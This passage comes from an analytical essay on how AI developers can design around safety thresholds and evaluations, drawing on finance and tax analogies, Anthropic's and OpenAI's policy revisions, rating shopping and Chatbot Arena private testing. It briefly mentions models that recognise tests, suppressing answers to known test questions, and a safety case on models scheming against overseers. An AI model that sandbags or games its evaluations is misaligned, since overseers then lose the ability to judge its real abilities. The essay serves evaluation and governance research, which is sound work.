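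*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that, despite this result, Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5*. Under the RSP, crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more biological uses, which the block arguably already did. The company would also have had to identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and share recommendations with policymakers. The judgement therefore probably saved Anthropic some work and embarrassment, but not a delay to the release.

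Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz accepted the November result but doubted that tests of this kind would detect a sudden jump in ability before it happened. Mythos 5.2 is more capable than the model judged in June, so if the November judgement was right, the June one almost certainly was too, at least under the revised wording. But if the new threshold is too high, all the judgements share the same error, so their agreement is not reassuring.

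### What the timing can prove

A company acting in good faith would often change its safety policy shortly before a release, even though the timing looks suspicious. People notice problems in a definition when they have to apply it, and they apply it when a new model is nearly ready. Frequent releases also make close timing more likely by chance. If a company releases a model every six weeks, a revision on a random day has a one-in-three chance of falling in the two weeks before a release. Anthropic revised its policy five times between February and July 2026.

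The direction of the changes is more informative. In finance, the agency's adjustments would have been less suspicious if half had been downward. Most of the Anthropic revisions described here made a threshold harder to cross or a standard easier to meet. But they are too few for a statistical test, and the company has also made decisions against its own interest. In 2025, for instance, it activated ASL-3 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Nine months later, according to Karnofsky, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

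Outsiders also cannot tell from timing whether a revision changed the outcome, because they need to know how the model would have fared under the old text. They can work this out for the virology trial, where both cut-offs were numbers, but not for Mythos 5, where Anthropic replaced one verbal description with another. Internal drafts could show whether a company began a revision before or after it saw a model's results.

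### How OpenAI applies its own wording

Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to adjust its safety requirements if another company releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the overall danger has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's. The public acknowledgement is the strongest condition because OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the others.

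Anthropic also makes some commitments depend on competitors, but in the opposite direction. If it has strong evidence that all rivals with highly capable models can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, it promises to match or exceed their precautions and to delay its models until it does. This duty applies only when the evidence about all of those rivals is good, so a company that doubts its rivals' safety can avoid it.

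A developer may not need to change its policy if the existing text is unclear. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by not following its own framework. It read the framework as calling for safeguards against misaligned behaviour in any model at that level, and said OpenAI had not put them in place.

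OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cybersecurity ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It had concluded from indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. OpenAI also accepted that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

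The dispute therefore depends on what the framework required and on whether the model was autonomous enough to meet the extra condition. OpenAI judged the model's autonomy much as Anthropic had assessed Opus 4.6, using indirect tests and the opinions of its own staff. Its interpretation of the framework may be what it had always meant, but outsiders learned of it only when OpenAI had a model to which the stricter reading would have applied. Drafts or internal guidance written before the model was tested would be better evidence of the original meaning than an explanation given after its release.

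## Making thresholds harder to design around

A developer can design around a threshold because it knows in advance what the test is and what the consequences of crossing would be. Evaluators and lawmakers can counter this, for example by hiding the test questions, setting the threshold well below the dangerous level, or making the consequences of crossing it less burdensome. No single change works against every way of designing around a threshold.

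### Hiding the questions

An evaluator can publish a threshold but keep the test questions secret. The developer then knows which subjects the test will cover but can't train a model to fail particular questions.

Edward Lazear's *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006) uses speed checks to explain when this kind of secrecy helps. Police can watch only a few stretches of road. If they announce which ones, drivers slow down there and speed everywhere else. If they keep the locations secret, drivers slow down everywhere, as long as the expected fine outweighs the benefit of speeding. Otherwise they speed everywhere, and the police would do better to announce the locations.

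Suppose an evaluator can check 10 of 100 areas of dangerous knowledge, and removing an area from a model costs the developer $1 million. If the evaluator announces the ten areas, the developer removes only those ten. If it picks them at random and in secret, the developer has a 10% chance of being fined for each area it leaves in. With a fine of $20 million per area, leaving one in costs $2 million on average, so the developer removes all 100. With a fine of $5 million, leaving one in costs only $500,000 on average, so the developer removes none. The maximum penalty under SB 53, $1 million per violation, would be far too small in this example.

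*Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer, 2018) models a worker with two tasks who knows which one is easier, while the employer does not. If the worker knows the pay formula, he concentrates on whichever task pays best for the effort. If he doesn't know which task will count for more, he has a reason to hedge by spreading his effort across both. But he also bears more risk, and the employer has to pay him for it. Secrecy is more likely to be worth this cost when the employer needs both tasks done well and the worker doesn't strongly prefer either.

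Tests for dangerous abilities meet the first of these conditions, since a model that is harmless in chemistry but not in biology is still dangerous. They may not meet the other, because suppressing a list of facts is probably much easier than removing a general skill at solving laboratory problems, and the developer knows this. Uncertainty about the result may also lead honest companies to delay a release or build safeguards they don't need.

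Secret test questions can lose their secrecy through use, because a developer can record any that an evaluator sends to a model running on the developer's own servers. If the evaluator has 1,000 questions and draws 100 at random for each new model, the developer will have seen about 52% of them after seven models. Secrecy also requires an outside evaluator, since a developer that writes its own test already knows the questions. It doesn't address weak elicitation or models that recognize any test as a test.

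### Private tests in a simulated market

Researchers can't rerun the AI industry with private tests instead of public ones, so Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, built a simulation of it at Stanford. The simulation covers 40 months and includes six developers, an evaluator, a regulator, news media, four kinds of funders and 51 groups of users. Language models make the decisions for the developers, regulator and funders in one version, while fixed rules determine them in the other.

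Each simulated AI model has six abilities, such as reasoning, coding and knowledge. Each of 13 benchmarks scores models on a weighted mix of these abilities, with weights the developers can't see. The developers guess the weights from their scores and invest accordingly. Users' satisfaction depends on a model's actual abilities and on what the users need. For each benchmark, the researchers measured the gap between the published score and the satisfaction of the users whose needs best matched it.

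They then compared a market where all benchmarks were public with one where all were private. Private tests narrowed the gap on 10 of the 13 benchmarks and widened it on instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. When language models made the decisions, those three gaps widened in all ten runs. In the rule-based version, private tests narrowed nine gaps and widened four.

The gaps could widen because the private versions gave the abilities slightly different weights. The public clinical benchmark gave most weight to knowledge. Its private version gave more weight to reasoning, which the developers had improved because the benchmarks as a whole rewarded it. For example, a model that scores 50 for knowledge and 70 for reasoning gets 57 overall if the weights are 65% and 35%, but 60 if they are equal, even though it is no better at helping doctors.

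When Dave and colleagues kept the tests private but left the weights alone, the consistent pattern disappeared, and each gap widened in 40–70% of runs. In the rule-based version, 93–96% of the change came from scoring the same abilities differently, and very little from developers investing differently. The simulation is therefore weak evidence on Lazear's question of whether secrecy improves behaviour, but better evidence that a private test can go wrong if it doesn't measure the same thing as the public one.

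The researchers chose the benchmarks' weights themselves, and the clinical and legal gaps never widened in the rule-based runs that started with a different set of benchmarks. They present the results as hypotheses for others to test. The simulation also doesn't cover a developer that would rather score low, because all its developers wanted high scores and it leaves out the internal tests on which companies base their safety decisions. An evaluator of dangerous abilities could still apply the lesson by giving both versions of a test to models whose developers had no reason to train for either, and checking that the scores agree.

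### Leaving a margin

An evaluator can also set a warning line below the real threshold. Anthropic's first policy measured the gap between them in effective compute, meaning training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The company was to test its models after every fourfold increase, and the tests were meant to give a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase away from the dangerous ability. A model that just avoided the warning should then still be below the threshold at its next test.

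To set the warning line, testers have to predict how quickly scores will rise. Suppose the threshold is a score of 50 and each doubling of effective compute is expected to add 5 points. A sixfold increase is about 2.6 doublings, or 13 points, so the warning line is 37. A model that scores 36 should reach 46 after the next fourfold increase. But if each doubling adds 10 points, it reaches 56 and crosses the threshold with no warning.

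In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had not explicitly designed its evaluations in one unnamed domain to establish the sixfold buffer, and had relied instead on observation and rough estimates. It considered the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need numerical predictions later.

The policy Anthropic adopted that month replaced tests specified in advance with a requirement to argue that a model was "sufficiently far" from each threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains in its changelog that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious. Both problems are real, but outsiders can check a number more easily than a judgement about what is far enough. The survey on Claude Opus 4.6 later showed how much such judgements can depend on a questionnaire's wording.

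A margin protects mainly against honest mistakes. In the example, it would make up for an elicitation gap of 10 points but not one of 20. A developer could still aim for a score just below the warning line, but its model would be further from the danger than one aimed just below the threshold. A margin also causes more false alarms, because some models will trigger the warning long before they can do any harm.

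### Duties that rise gradually

Until late 2014, the UK's tax on house purchases jumped at certain prices. The buyer of a £250,000 house paid 1% of the price, or £2,500, while the buyer of a £250,001 house paid 3%, or about £7,500. Michael Best and Henrik Kleven found in *Housing Market Responses to Transaction Taxes* (2018) that sales bunched just below such jumps and were scarce just above them. In December 2014, the government changed the tax so that each rate applied only to the part of the price above its threshold, which meant that the first pound above £250,000 added five pence to the buyer's tax.

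The same change would greatly reduce the incentive to stop at a compute threshold T. In the earlier illustrative model, a sudden cost of $25 million led every developer that wanted between T and 1.65T to stop at T. If the cost instead rose by the same amount with each doubling of compute above T, reaching $25 million at 10T, only developers that wanted up to about 1.06T would stop at T. Those that wanted more would use about 5% less compute than they otherwise would.

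Some duties are hard to divide this way. A company can write a shorter report, but it can't usefully install half of a system for protecting a model against theft. SB 53's two levels of duties are only a partial solution because the duties still jump at each level. Anthropic suggests in its policy that it might make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds below the one for automated research, with milder versions of the same safeguards. The February 2026 version contained the same suggestion, but the company had not added any such thresholds by July.

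### Measuring more than one thing

The European Commission can decide that a model below the AI Act's compute threshold poses systemic risk. It can consider the number of parameters, the training data, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results and the number of users. The law presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market if it has at least 10,000 registered business users there. A developer that cuts only its training compute can still come under the stricter duties for models with systemic risk.

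A rule is easier to design around if it applies only when every limit is exceeded. The American chip rule of 2022 restricted a chip only if it was over both limits, so Nvidia could escape it by lowering one. SB 53's heavier duties also apply only to developers with both high compute and high revenue. If exceeding either limit is enough, a company has to stay below both, but the rule will also catch more harmless cases. For example, three independent tests that each raise a false alarm 5% of the time will together raise at least one about 14% of the time.

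Companies can also adjust their behavior to several measures at once. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, uses about a dozen indicators to decide which banks are important enough to need extra capital. Some banks shrank the relevant activities at the end of the year, when regulators measured them. In 2024 the committee proposed using averages over the year instead. Developers can similarly prepare for a single test of an AI model just before release. Repeated tests during training and after release would be harder to prepare for.

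Companies have begun to propose measures for AI development as well. Pachocki's proposed limits, which Kaplan discusses, would combine pretraining loss with other measurements. A company would promise not to cross each limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations monitor these measures from inside the company. They are meant to inform the public and do not oblige the company to act, so it has less reason to distort them.

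### Rules about purpose

Lawmakers can also make it illegal to deliberately avoid a threshold. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and since 1986 it has been a crime to split a transaction to avoid the report. A customer can legally deposit $9,500 if that was the day's takings, but dividing $19,000 into two deposits to avoid the report is an offence, even if the money is legal.

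Purpose is hard to prove. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to show that the defendant knew that splitting cash transactions to avoid bank reporting was illegal. Congress removed that requirement within the year. Enforcement then caught many people who were not the law's main target. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reported in 2017 that the money came from legal sources in most of the seizure cases it sampled.

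An AI law could treat two companies as one developer if they divided a training run mainly to stay below a threshold. SB 53 already has a simpler rule for revenue, which counts the revenue of a company's affiliates regardless of why the group is structured that way. A broad ban on using less training compute to avoid legal duties would be much harder to enforce, because using less compute also saves money. It could also punish changes that make a model safer, such as removing pathogen data. A better rule would apply only when a change lowers a model's measured danger but not its actual danger.

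### Making it cheaper to admit a crossing

All of these remedies either keep the penalty for crossing a threshold or spread it out. Anthropic instead reduced the penalty it had set for itself.

A company is tempted to deny crossing a threshold when admitting it would cost more than the expected cost of being caught lying. Suppose a pause would cost $2 billion, and a false denial would cost $5 billion if exposed but has only a 20% chance of exposure. Denial then costs $1 billion on average, half as much as admitting the crossing. Outside review can raise the chance of exposure. A company can also make admission less expensive. If crossing the threshold requires only $20 million of extra safeguards and reports, admitting it costs far less than denying it.

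Anthropic used to describe its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied that it would pause if the safeguards weren't ready. The commitment had an exception for when a rival was about to cross a threshold without equivalent protections, and Anthropic broadened that exception in the policy's second version.

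The version of February 2026 dropped the implied commitment to pause and introduced two kinds of document:

- A Risk Report, published every three to six months, assesses the overall risk from Anthropic's models and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify it. Anthropic promises to acknowledge significant risks even if rivals' models make its own contribution look small.
- A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for safety and security. Anthropic reports on its progress, but the goals are not binding.

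Anthropic still promises to delay in a few cases. If it has clear evidence that it alone will soon have a model above the research threshold, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.

Karnofsky, who had felt pressure under the old policy to conclude that capabilities were absent, argues that staff can write more honestly about risk when no conclusion would halt the company's work. He also doubted that such a policy would have made any frontier developer slow down much unilaterally. In his view, the old RSP motivated people mostly because everyone at the company knew that its goals were public and had the leadership's support, so anything that endangered those goals met resistance. After Anthropic published a report on its ASL-3 protections, for example, staff who discussed loosening a safeguard often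 pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in the next update. Karnofsky accepts that nothing in the new policy forces a company to write a good report, and he wasn't certain that the roadmaps would motivate people as strongly as the old RSP had.

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, in a GovAI post, first reacted negatively to the change but came to support much of it. Anthropic could have kept its promise and either fallen behind its rivals or relied on the exception, which would have given it a reason to play down the risk its own models added. Williams and Freund thought it better to drop the promise openly. But they expected an admission of unacceptable risk in a report to cause less alarm than a pause would. They also thought Anthropic could have made more unconditional commitments without giving up much, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval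 for its most capable models.

### The case for consequences

Critics reply that if a company can cross a threshold, publish a report and carry on, the threshold mainly determines which documents the company writes. In their view, admitting a crossing has become easy only because it no longer changes what the company does.

In November 2026, shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI and say it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) traces the more specific charge, that Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, to the Center's announcement of the same day, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). Anthropic did weaken its pledges, but "quietly" is a poor description because the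 company published an explanation with the February rewrite.

The events of that month offer some evidence on both sides. When Anthropic declared its research threshold met, it was using a definition close to the old policy's highest threshold for automated research, which would have required a pause or slowdown. Anthropic might have been much slower to make the declaration if meeting the threshold had still required either. But METR had already told the company that its July models had plausibly crossed the threshold, so outside scrutiny may explain the declaration just as well as the milder consequences do.

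Then, on November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic had clarified in April that it could still pause when its policy didn't require it to. The announcement counts against the critics, because Anthropic held back despite its weaker formal commitment. However, the pause concerned general release, while the old commitment had also covered training. The announcement also came less than two weeks after the statement, and outsiders can't tell how much public criticism influenced it.

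Karnofsky's argument also depended on rivals refusing to slow down. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that in September the four largest AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another. This makes his premise weaker than it was in February, although the companies endorsed slowing down without committing to it. If rivals do slow down, a promise to pause will put Anthropic at less of a disadvantage.

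OpenAI's decision on Astra suggests that a developer can be candid about its model reaching a threshold even when this has consequences. OpenAI declared the model Critical although this brought expensive requirements, which it was able to meet within weeks. This fits Karnofsky's view that companies respond best to demanding goals they can achieve.

Reports can replace penalties only if readers can judge the reports. In its October assessment of Anthropic, METR had the right to disclose whether the company had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore knew that much of the best evidence was missing, but they couldn't weigh it.

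A law could impose the penalty that a company won't impose on itself. California's law does this, but it may encourage vague promises, because a large developer must follow the framework it publishes and could be fined for breaking any specific commitment in it. As GovAI notes, Anthropic now has a separate compliance framework for its legal duties, which may leave some of the RSP's more ambitious goals beyond the law's reach.

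### Matching remedies to routes

| Route | Most useful remedy | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping just below a compute threshold | Duties that rise gradually | Training a dangerous model with little compute |
| Lowering only the quantity that the rule measures | Several measures, any one of which is enough | Risks that none of them measures |
| Dividing a project between companies | Rules on affiliates and purpose | Divisions with a plausible business reason |
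| Suppressing answers to a known test | Secret questions from a large pool | Weak elicitation, and models that recognize tests |
| Putting little effort into elicitation | A margin below the threshold | Elicitation gaps larger than the margin |
| Judging a close case to be below the line | Consequences the company can afford | Crossings that change too little |

None of these remedies prevents a company from rewriting its own threshold. Under Anthropic's current RSP, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic can publish the new text on the day it takes effect. A company could promise that any change that loosens a threshold will apply only to models it has not yet begun to test. Under such a rule, Anthropic could still have corrected a badly written definition, but it would have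 had to judge the model it was already testing by the old definition.

These remedies also don't address lenient assessors, who can undo several of them. Secret questions work only if the evaluator keeps them secret, and a margin works only if someone is willing to report that a model has entered it. A developer that can replace its evaluator may be able to find one who will reveal the questions and won't report that the model has entered the margin.

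## Choosing the assessor and publishing the best result

A developer can benefit from choosing among assessors even if all of them are honest. If it asks three assessors and publishes only the most favourable result, that result will usually be too favourable, because each assessor makes different mistakes. Economists call this practice rating shopping.

### How honest ratings become inflated

Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp published a model of rating shopping in 2009. In the model, each rating agency gives an honest estimate of a security's value, with errors that average zero. The issuer collects several estimates and decides which to publish. Investors don't allow for the ratings the issuer withheld, so published ratings are too high on average.

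The size of the effect depends on how much the agencies disagree. If their errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the better of two ratings is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the truth, and the best of three is 0.85 above it.

AI developers usually want a low score on a test of dangerous abilities, but the arithmetic is the same. If a model is over a capability threshold by half a standard deviation of the assessors' errors, a single assessor will wrongly place it below the threshold 31% of the time. Three assessors will all get it right 33% of the time (0.69 × 0.69 × 0.69), so at least one will clear the model 67% of the time.

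| Assessors asked | Average error of the most favourable result, in standard deviations | Chance that at least one clears a model 0.5 standard deviations over the line | The same for a model 1 standard deviation over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 31% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 52% | 29% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 67% | 40% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 84% | 58% |

If the developer published all three of these assessments, their average would wrongly clear the first model 19% of the time, compared with 31% for one assessor.

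Assessors who use similar tests will make some of the same mistakes, so a developer gains less by choosing the most favourable of their results. If half of the variance in their errors is shared, the best of three results is on average about 0.60 standard deviations too favourable, compared with 0.85 if the errors are independent. Averaging the results also helps less, because it can't remove shared errors.

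Skreta and Veldkamp argued that issuers shop for ratings more when securities are complex. Agencies give a simple security almost the same rating, so the issuer may as well publish every rating, which makes investors surer of the value and willing to pay more. Agencies disagree more about a complex security, so the issuer gains more by choosing among their ratings. Suppose an AI model is 5 points over a safety threshold. If assessors' errors have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, at least one of three assessors will score it below the threshold about 7% of the time. If the standard deviation is 10 points, that rises to 67%. Judging whether a model could replace a world-leading weapons specialist is probably closer to the case with larger errors, since there is no agreed test and a few experts' opinions can decide the result.

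### Disclosing every request

Investors in Skreta and Veldkamp's model are naive. Sangiorgi and Spatt (2015), in *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias*, asked whether issuers would still shop for ratings if investors understood the practice. In their model, an issuer has a project that is either good or bad and can buy a rating from each of two agencies. Each rating is either high or low.

If investors know which agencies the issuer approached, they will assume that any rating it withholds is low. The issuer then gains nothing by hiding a rating, so it publishes them all. In this model, requiring issuers to disclose each rating request would therefore end shopping, even without requiring them to disclose the ratings.

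If requests are secret, a single high rating could come from an issuer that asked once or from one that got a low rating first and tried again. Suppose half of all projects are good and each rating is right 80% of the time. If every issuer asks only once, a project with a high rating has an 80% chance of being good. Now suppose half of the issuers with a low first rating try the other agency and publish only a high result. A project with one published high rating then has a 76% chance of being good. Investors who understand this will pay a price that is fair on average. But a project with one low and one high rating has only a 50% chance of being good, and its issuer can still sell it at the price for a 76% chance. Some bad projects get funded as a result. Issuers that asked only once also get a lower price than they would if they could prove it.

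Sangiorgi and Spatt recommended that issuers disclose the preliminary ratings they receive. The US Securities and Exchange Commission had proposed such a rule in 2009 but did not adopt it.

This solution works only if readers assume the worst when a company says nothing, which they may not do with AI. According to Buck, a LessWrong author who works at Redwood Research, the project AI Lab Watch initially rated Google poorly on security because the company had disclosed little about it. Some people at Google DeepMind then said they found the ratings less credible. A company that discloses little can tell its staff and the public that its critics are uninformed, and the critics can't easily prove otherwise. Investors also lose money if they trust a hidden-rating scheme, but someone choosing a chatbot has little personal reason to penalise a missing biosecurity assessment.

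### Evidence from rated securities

If issuers shop for ratings, securities with only one published rating should do worse than others, because their issuers are the most likely to have hidden something. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2010) tested this using Pershing Square's published list of CDO assets, comparing the ratings of about 30,000 tranches at issuance with their ratings in January 2008.

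Before any adjustment, tranches with more ratings had higher downgrade rates, at 12.8% for those with one rating, 16.2% for two and 21.8% for three. But home-equity securities, which were among the riskiest, were the most likely to have three ratings. When Benmelech and Dlugosz allowed for the type of security and the year of issue, tranches with a single rating were 6.1 percentage points more likely to be downgraded. Among AAA tranches, the gap between one rating and two was 13.8 points, although another version of the calculation gave a smaller gap that could have been due to chance.

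Some issuers may have shopped for ratings by going straight to an agency they knew to be lenient. S&P had rated 70% of the tranches with only one rating, and the tranches that only S&P had rated were the most likely to be downgraded. In December 2005, after updating its criteria for CDOs, S&P put tranches from 18 deals on a watch list, and only S&P had rated 14 of those deals. S&P's model had assumed that defaults in different industries were unrelated, which made high ratings easier to get. An issuer that knew this could go straight to S&P instead of collecting several opinions and hoping that one was too high by mistake.

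Benmelech and Dlugosz cautioned that more than 80% of the tranches had two or three ratings, which left less room for shopping. Only 35 of the roughly 3,750 CDO tranches in their sample had a single rating, although the complexity of CDOs should have made shopping for ratings most attractive. Hiding all but one rating therefore can't explain much of the collapse in CDO ratings. An issuer could still have asked three agencies and left out the lowest rating. A single-rated tranche might also have done badly because its agency had lowered its standards to win the business, and these figures can't distinguish that from shopping.

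Company bonds provide more direct evidence. Mathias Kronlund's *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* estimated how favourable each agency tended to be towards each company. New bonds were more likely to have ratings from agencies that favoured the company, especially if they had only one rating. Issuers often delayed a less favourable rating until after they had sold the bond. The effects were strongest for complex bonds, as the theory predicts. Bonds with inflated ratings were more likely to default, but investors had allowed for the bias.

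### Private tests on a public leaderboard

A developer can also get a favorable result from a single assessor by submitting several versions of a model and publishing the result for only one. The best-documented example in AI comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to score and rank the models.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers had tested many unreleased models on Chatbot Arena under false names. Between January and March 2025, the researchers identified 10 such models from Google and 27 from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4. Meta's total was 43 when they included a separate leaderboard for models that process images. The operator gave developers their results privately, and the developers didn't have to publish them.

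These counts do not show that Meta released its highest scorer, because Singh and colleagues couldn't see the private scores. To find out what a developer could gain, they submitted two identical copies of a model made by Cohere, the AI company where many of them worked. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four models ranked between them. With a 17-point gap, the higher-scoring model should win about 52% of votes against the other. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

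Arena, the leaderboard's operator, replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so their scores differed by no more than chance would explain. That is true, but a developer that publishes only the higher score still benefits from chance. With margins of error of about 21 points either way, the best of 27 identical copies would score roughly 20 points too high on average. Arena put the boost at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The two figures need not conflict, because chance affects scores less as the number of votes grows. Arena also said that the boost disappears as users cast new votes after a model's release.

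The two sides also disagreed about whether the system was fair. Singh and colleagues thought only some developers knew they could test several versions, and they found no private models from academic labs. Arena said that every developer could, that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. Cohere competes on the leaderboard, so its researchers had an interest in the dispute, as did Arena.

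New votes correct for luck, but they don't help if the developer tested a different model from the one it released. Meta's entry was an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick. In a statement Willison (2025) reproduced, the operator said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised this version to appeal to human voters. The operator then added the version the public could download.

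The operator has since tightened its rules. At first it promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until that model had 2,000 new votes. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), it now treats the score of any model that developers first tested anonymously as preliminary until enough new votes come in. A developer that wants a score published shortly before release must also confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical.

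Developers may still test several versions of a model privately and withdraw them, and Arena reports those results only to the developer. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every result and to limit each developer to a fixed number of versions, such as three at a time. Without such rules, a reader can't tell whether a model was the only version its developer tested or the best of 30.

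Arena argues that helping developers find their best model is good, and choosing the best of several versions can produce a better product. A developer that chose the version with the lowest score for dangerous abilities could also end up with a safer model, but it would need to test that version again to find out how much of the low score was luck.

### How developers arrange outside assessments

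Developers can test a chatbot on a leaderboard with little effort because the public does the voting. Safety assessments require specialists and often confidential information, so developers have fewer assessors to choose from but more control over each assessment.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that, at the start of the year, developers took part in assessments voluntarily and negotiated a separate, usually confidential contract for each one. The contract settled what the assessor could examine and publish. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI models, so they know these arrangements at first hand but would also benefit from more demand for assessments.

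Most assessors could only send prompts to a model and read its answers. A few, including METR, Apollo Research and the British and American government institutes, had sometimes received more, such as a model's written reasoning, versions without safeguards or some internal documents. Assessments often lasted only days and rarely more than a few weeks. Developers often declined to promise not to train on the assessors' questions, which makes it hard to keep a test secret.

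The conditions a developer sets for an assessment can matter as much as its choice of assessor. A developer that gives a strict assessor three days and no tools may get the same reassuring result as one that gives a lenient assessor a month. Readers may not be able to tell these cases apart, because developers' reports have often left out the methods and sometimes the assessor's name.

Shopping among assessors is probably still uncommon, since there are so few of them. Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised organisations had only a few hundred full-time staff working on the safety of frontier AI, and many of these organisations concentrate on one kind of risk. A developer that wants three independent opinions on whether its model helps with biological weapons may struggle to find them. For now, it is easier for a developer to avoid an unfavourable assessment by not commissioning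 one. Shopping will become easier as the number of assessors grows, so Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms to prevent it.

### Anthropic's rules for choosing reviewers

Under version 3.4 of its RSP, Anthropic selects outside reviewers for its Risk Reports after consulting its board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. The trust's outside trustees can therefore reject a reviewer they think is too friendly to the company.

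Reviewers need experience in evaluating dangerous abilities and must know how such evaluations can mislead. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and their superiors can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also can't have close personal relationships with anyone who works there. The policy defines these relationships as family ties, romantic relationships and shared homes, so an ordinary friendship doesn't count.

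Anthropic also says reviewers should not be teams whose revenue, reputation and success "depend entirely" on working with it and similar companies. Read literally, this would allow a team that gets 90% of its income from AI developers. The policy doesn't set a waiting period before a reviewer can take a job at Anthropic.

The terms of the review itself are generous to reviewers. They see the Risk Report with only the redactions that Anthropic needs to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. They must not reveal confidential details, such as a model's size and cost, but they can otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of how Anthropic treated them. METR had weaker rights when it reviewed the section on misalignment, because Anthropic could have vetoed publication. But Anthropic may divide a report among several reviewers according to their expertise, so there may be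 no reviewer who judges the whole case.

The review usually comes too late to affect the decision. Reviewers receive a report after Anthropic's leaders have approved it, within a week of when the board and the Trust get it. Anthropic asks reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days, and hopes eventually to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust see the report.

Anthropic itself judges whether a report meets the two conditions for a compulsory review. The company decides whether a model has crossed the threshold for automated research, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can each decide that the redactions are too heavy for readers to judge the report. The Trust therefore can't make a review compulsory if the company says the model is below the threshold. It can still request a review, but that review may be private.

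November's declaration rested on expectations of future models, so Anthropic could still argue that a particular current model is below the research threshold.

Sangiorgi and Spatt's work points to another gap in the policy, which doesn't require Anthropic to say which reviewers it considered or approached before choosing one. Anthropic also usually asks trusted outsiders for feedback on a draft report, but it doesn't have to publish their comments. Listing everyone it asked would take little effort and reveal no technical secrets. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but this wouldn't reveal shopping for favorable reviews if the procedures allow it.

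### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI also has continuing relationships with outside assessors and government institutes. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, it let outsiders criticise drafts of its risk assessment and recommend changes. When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it considered how capable OpenAI expected its later models to be, relying partly on what the company had told it privately. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models. A rival has less reason than a contractor to be lenient, but it still has some, because each company knows that the other will publish findings about it too.

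Google DeepMind has been less open about its assessors. According to Brundage and colleagues, it often mentions outside assessments without naming who did them, and it is usually unclear whether those assessors may discuss their work. This makes shopping much harder to detect, because nobody can check whether the company changed assessors after a bad result. But an assessor may have its own reasons to stay anonymous, so the secrecy isn't evidence of shopping. Google DeepMind has also allowed at least one outside review of a safety case, which argued that its models could not scheme against their overseers. Buck classifies that review as relying only on evidence that readers could see.

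OpenAI and Anthropic are easier to check than Google DeepMind, but all three choose their own assessors when the law doesn't require an assessment. Even when a company names its assessor, readers still need to know which others it turned down.

### Has a developer dropped an assessor for a harsh finding?

In finance, a strict assessor can lose business. Sangiorgi and Spatt cite a 2007 report that Moody's share of ratings for commercial mortgage deals fell from 75% to 25% after it raised its standards.

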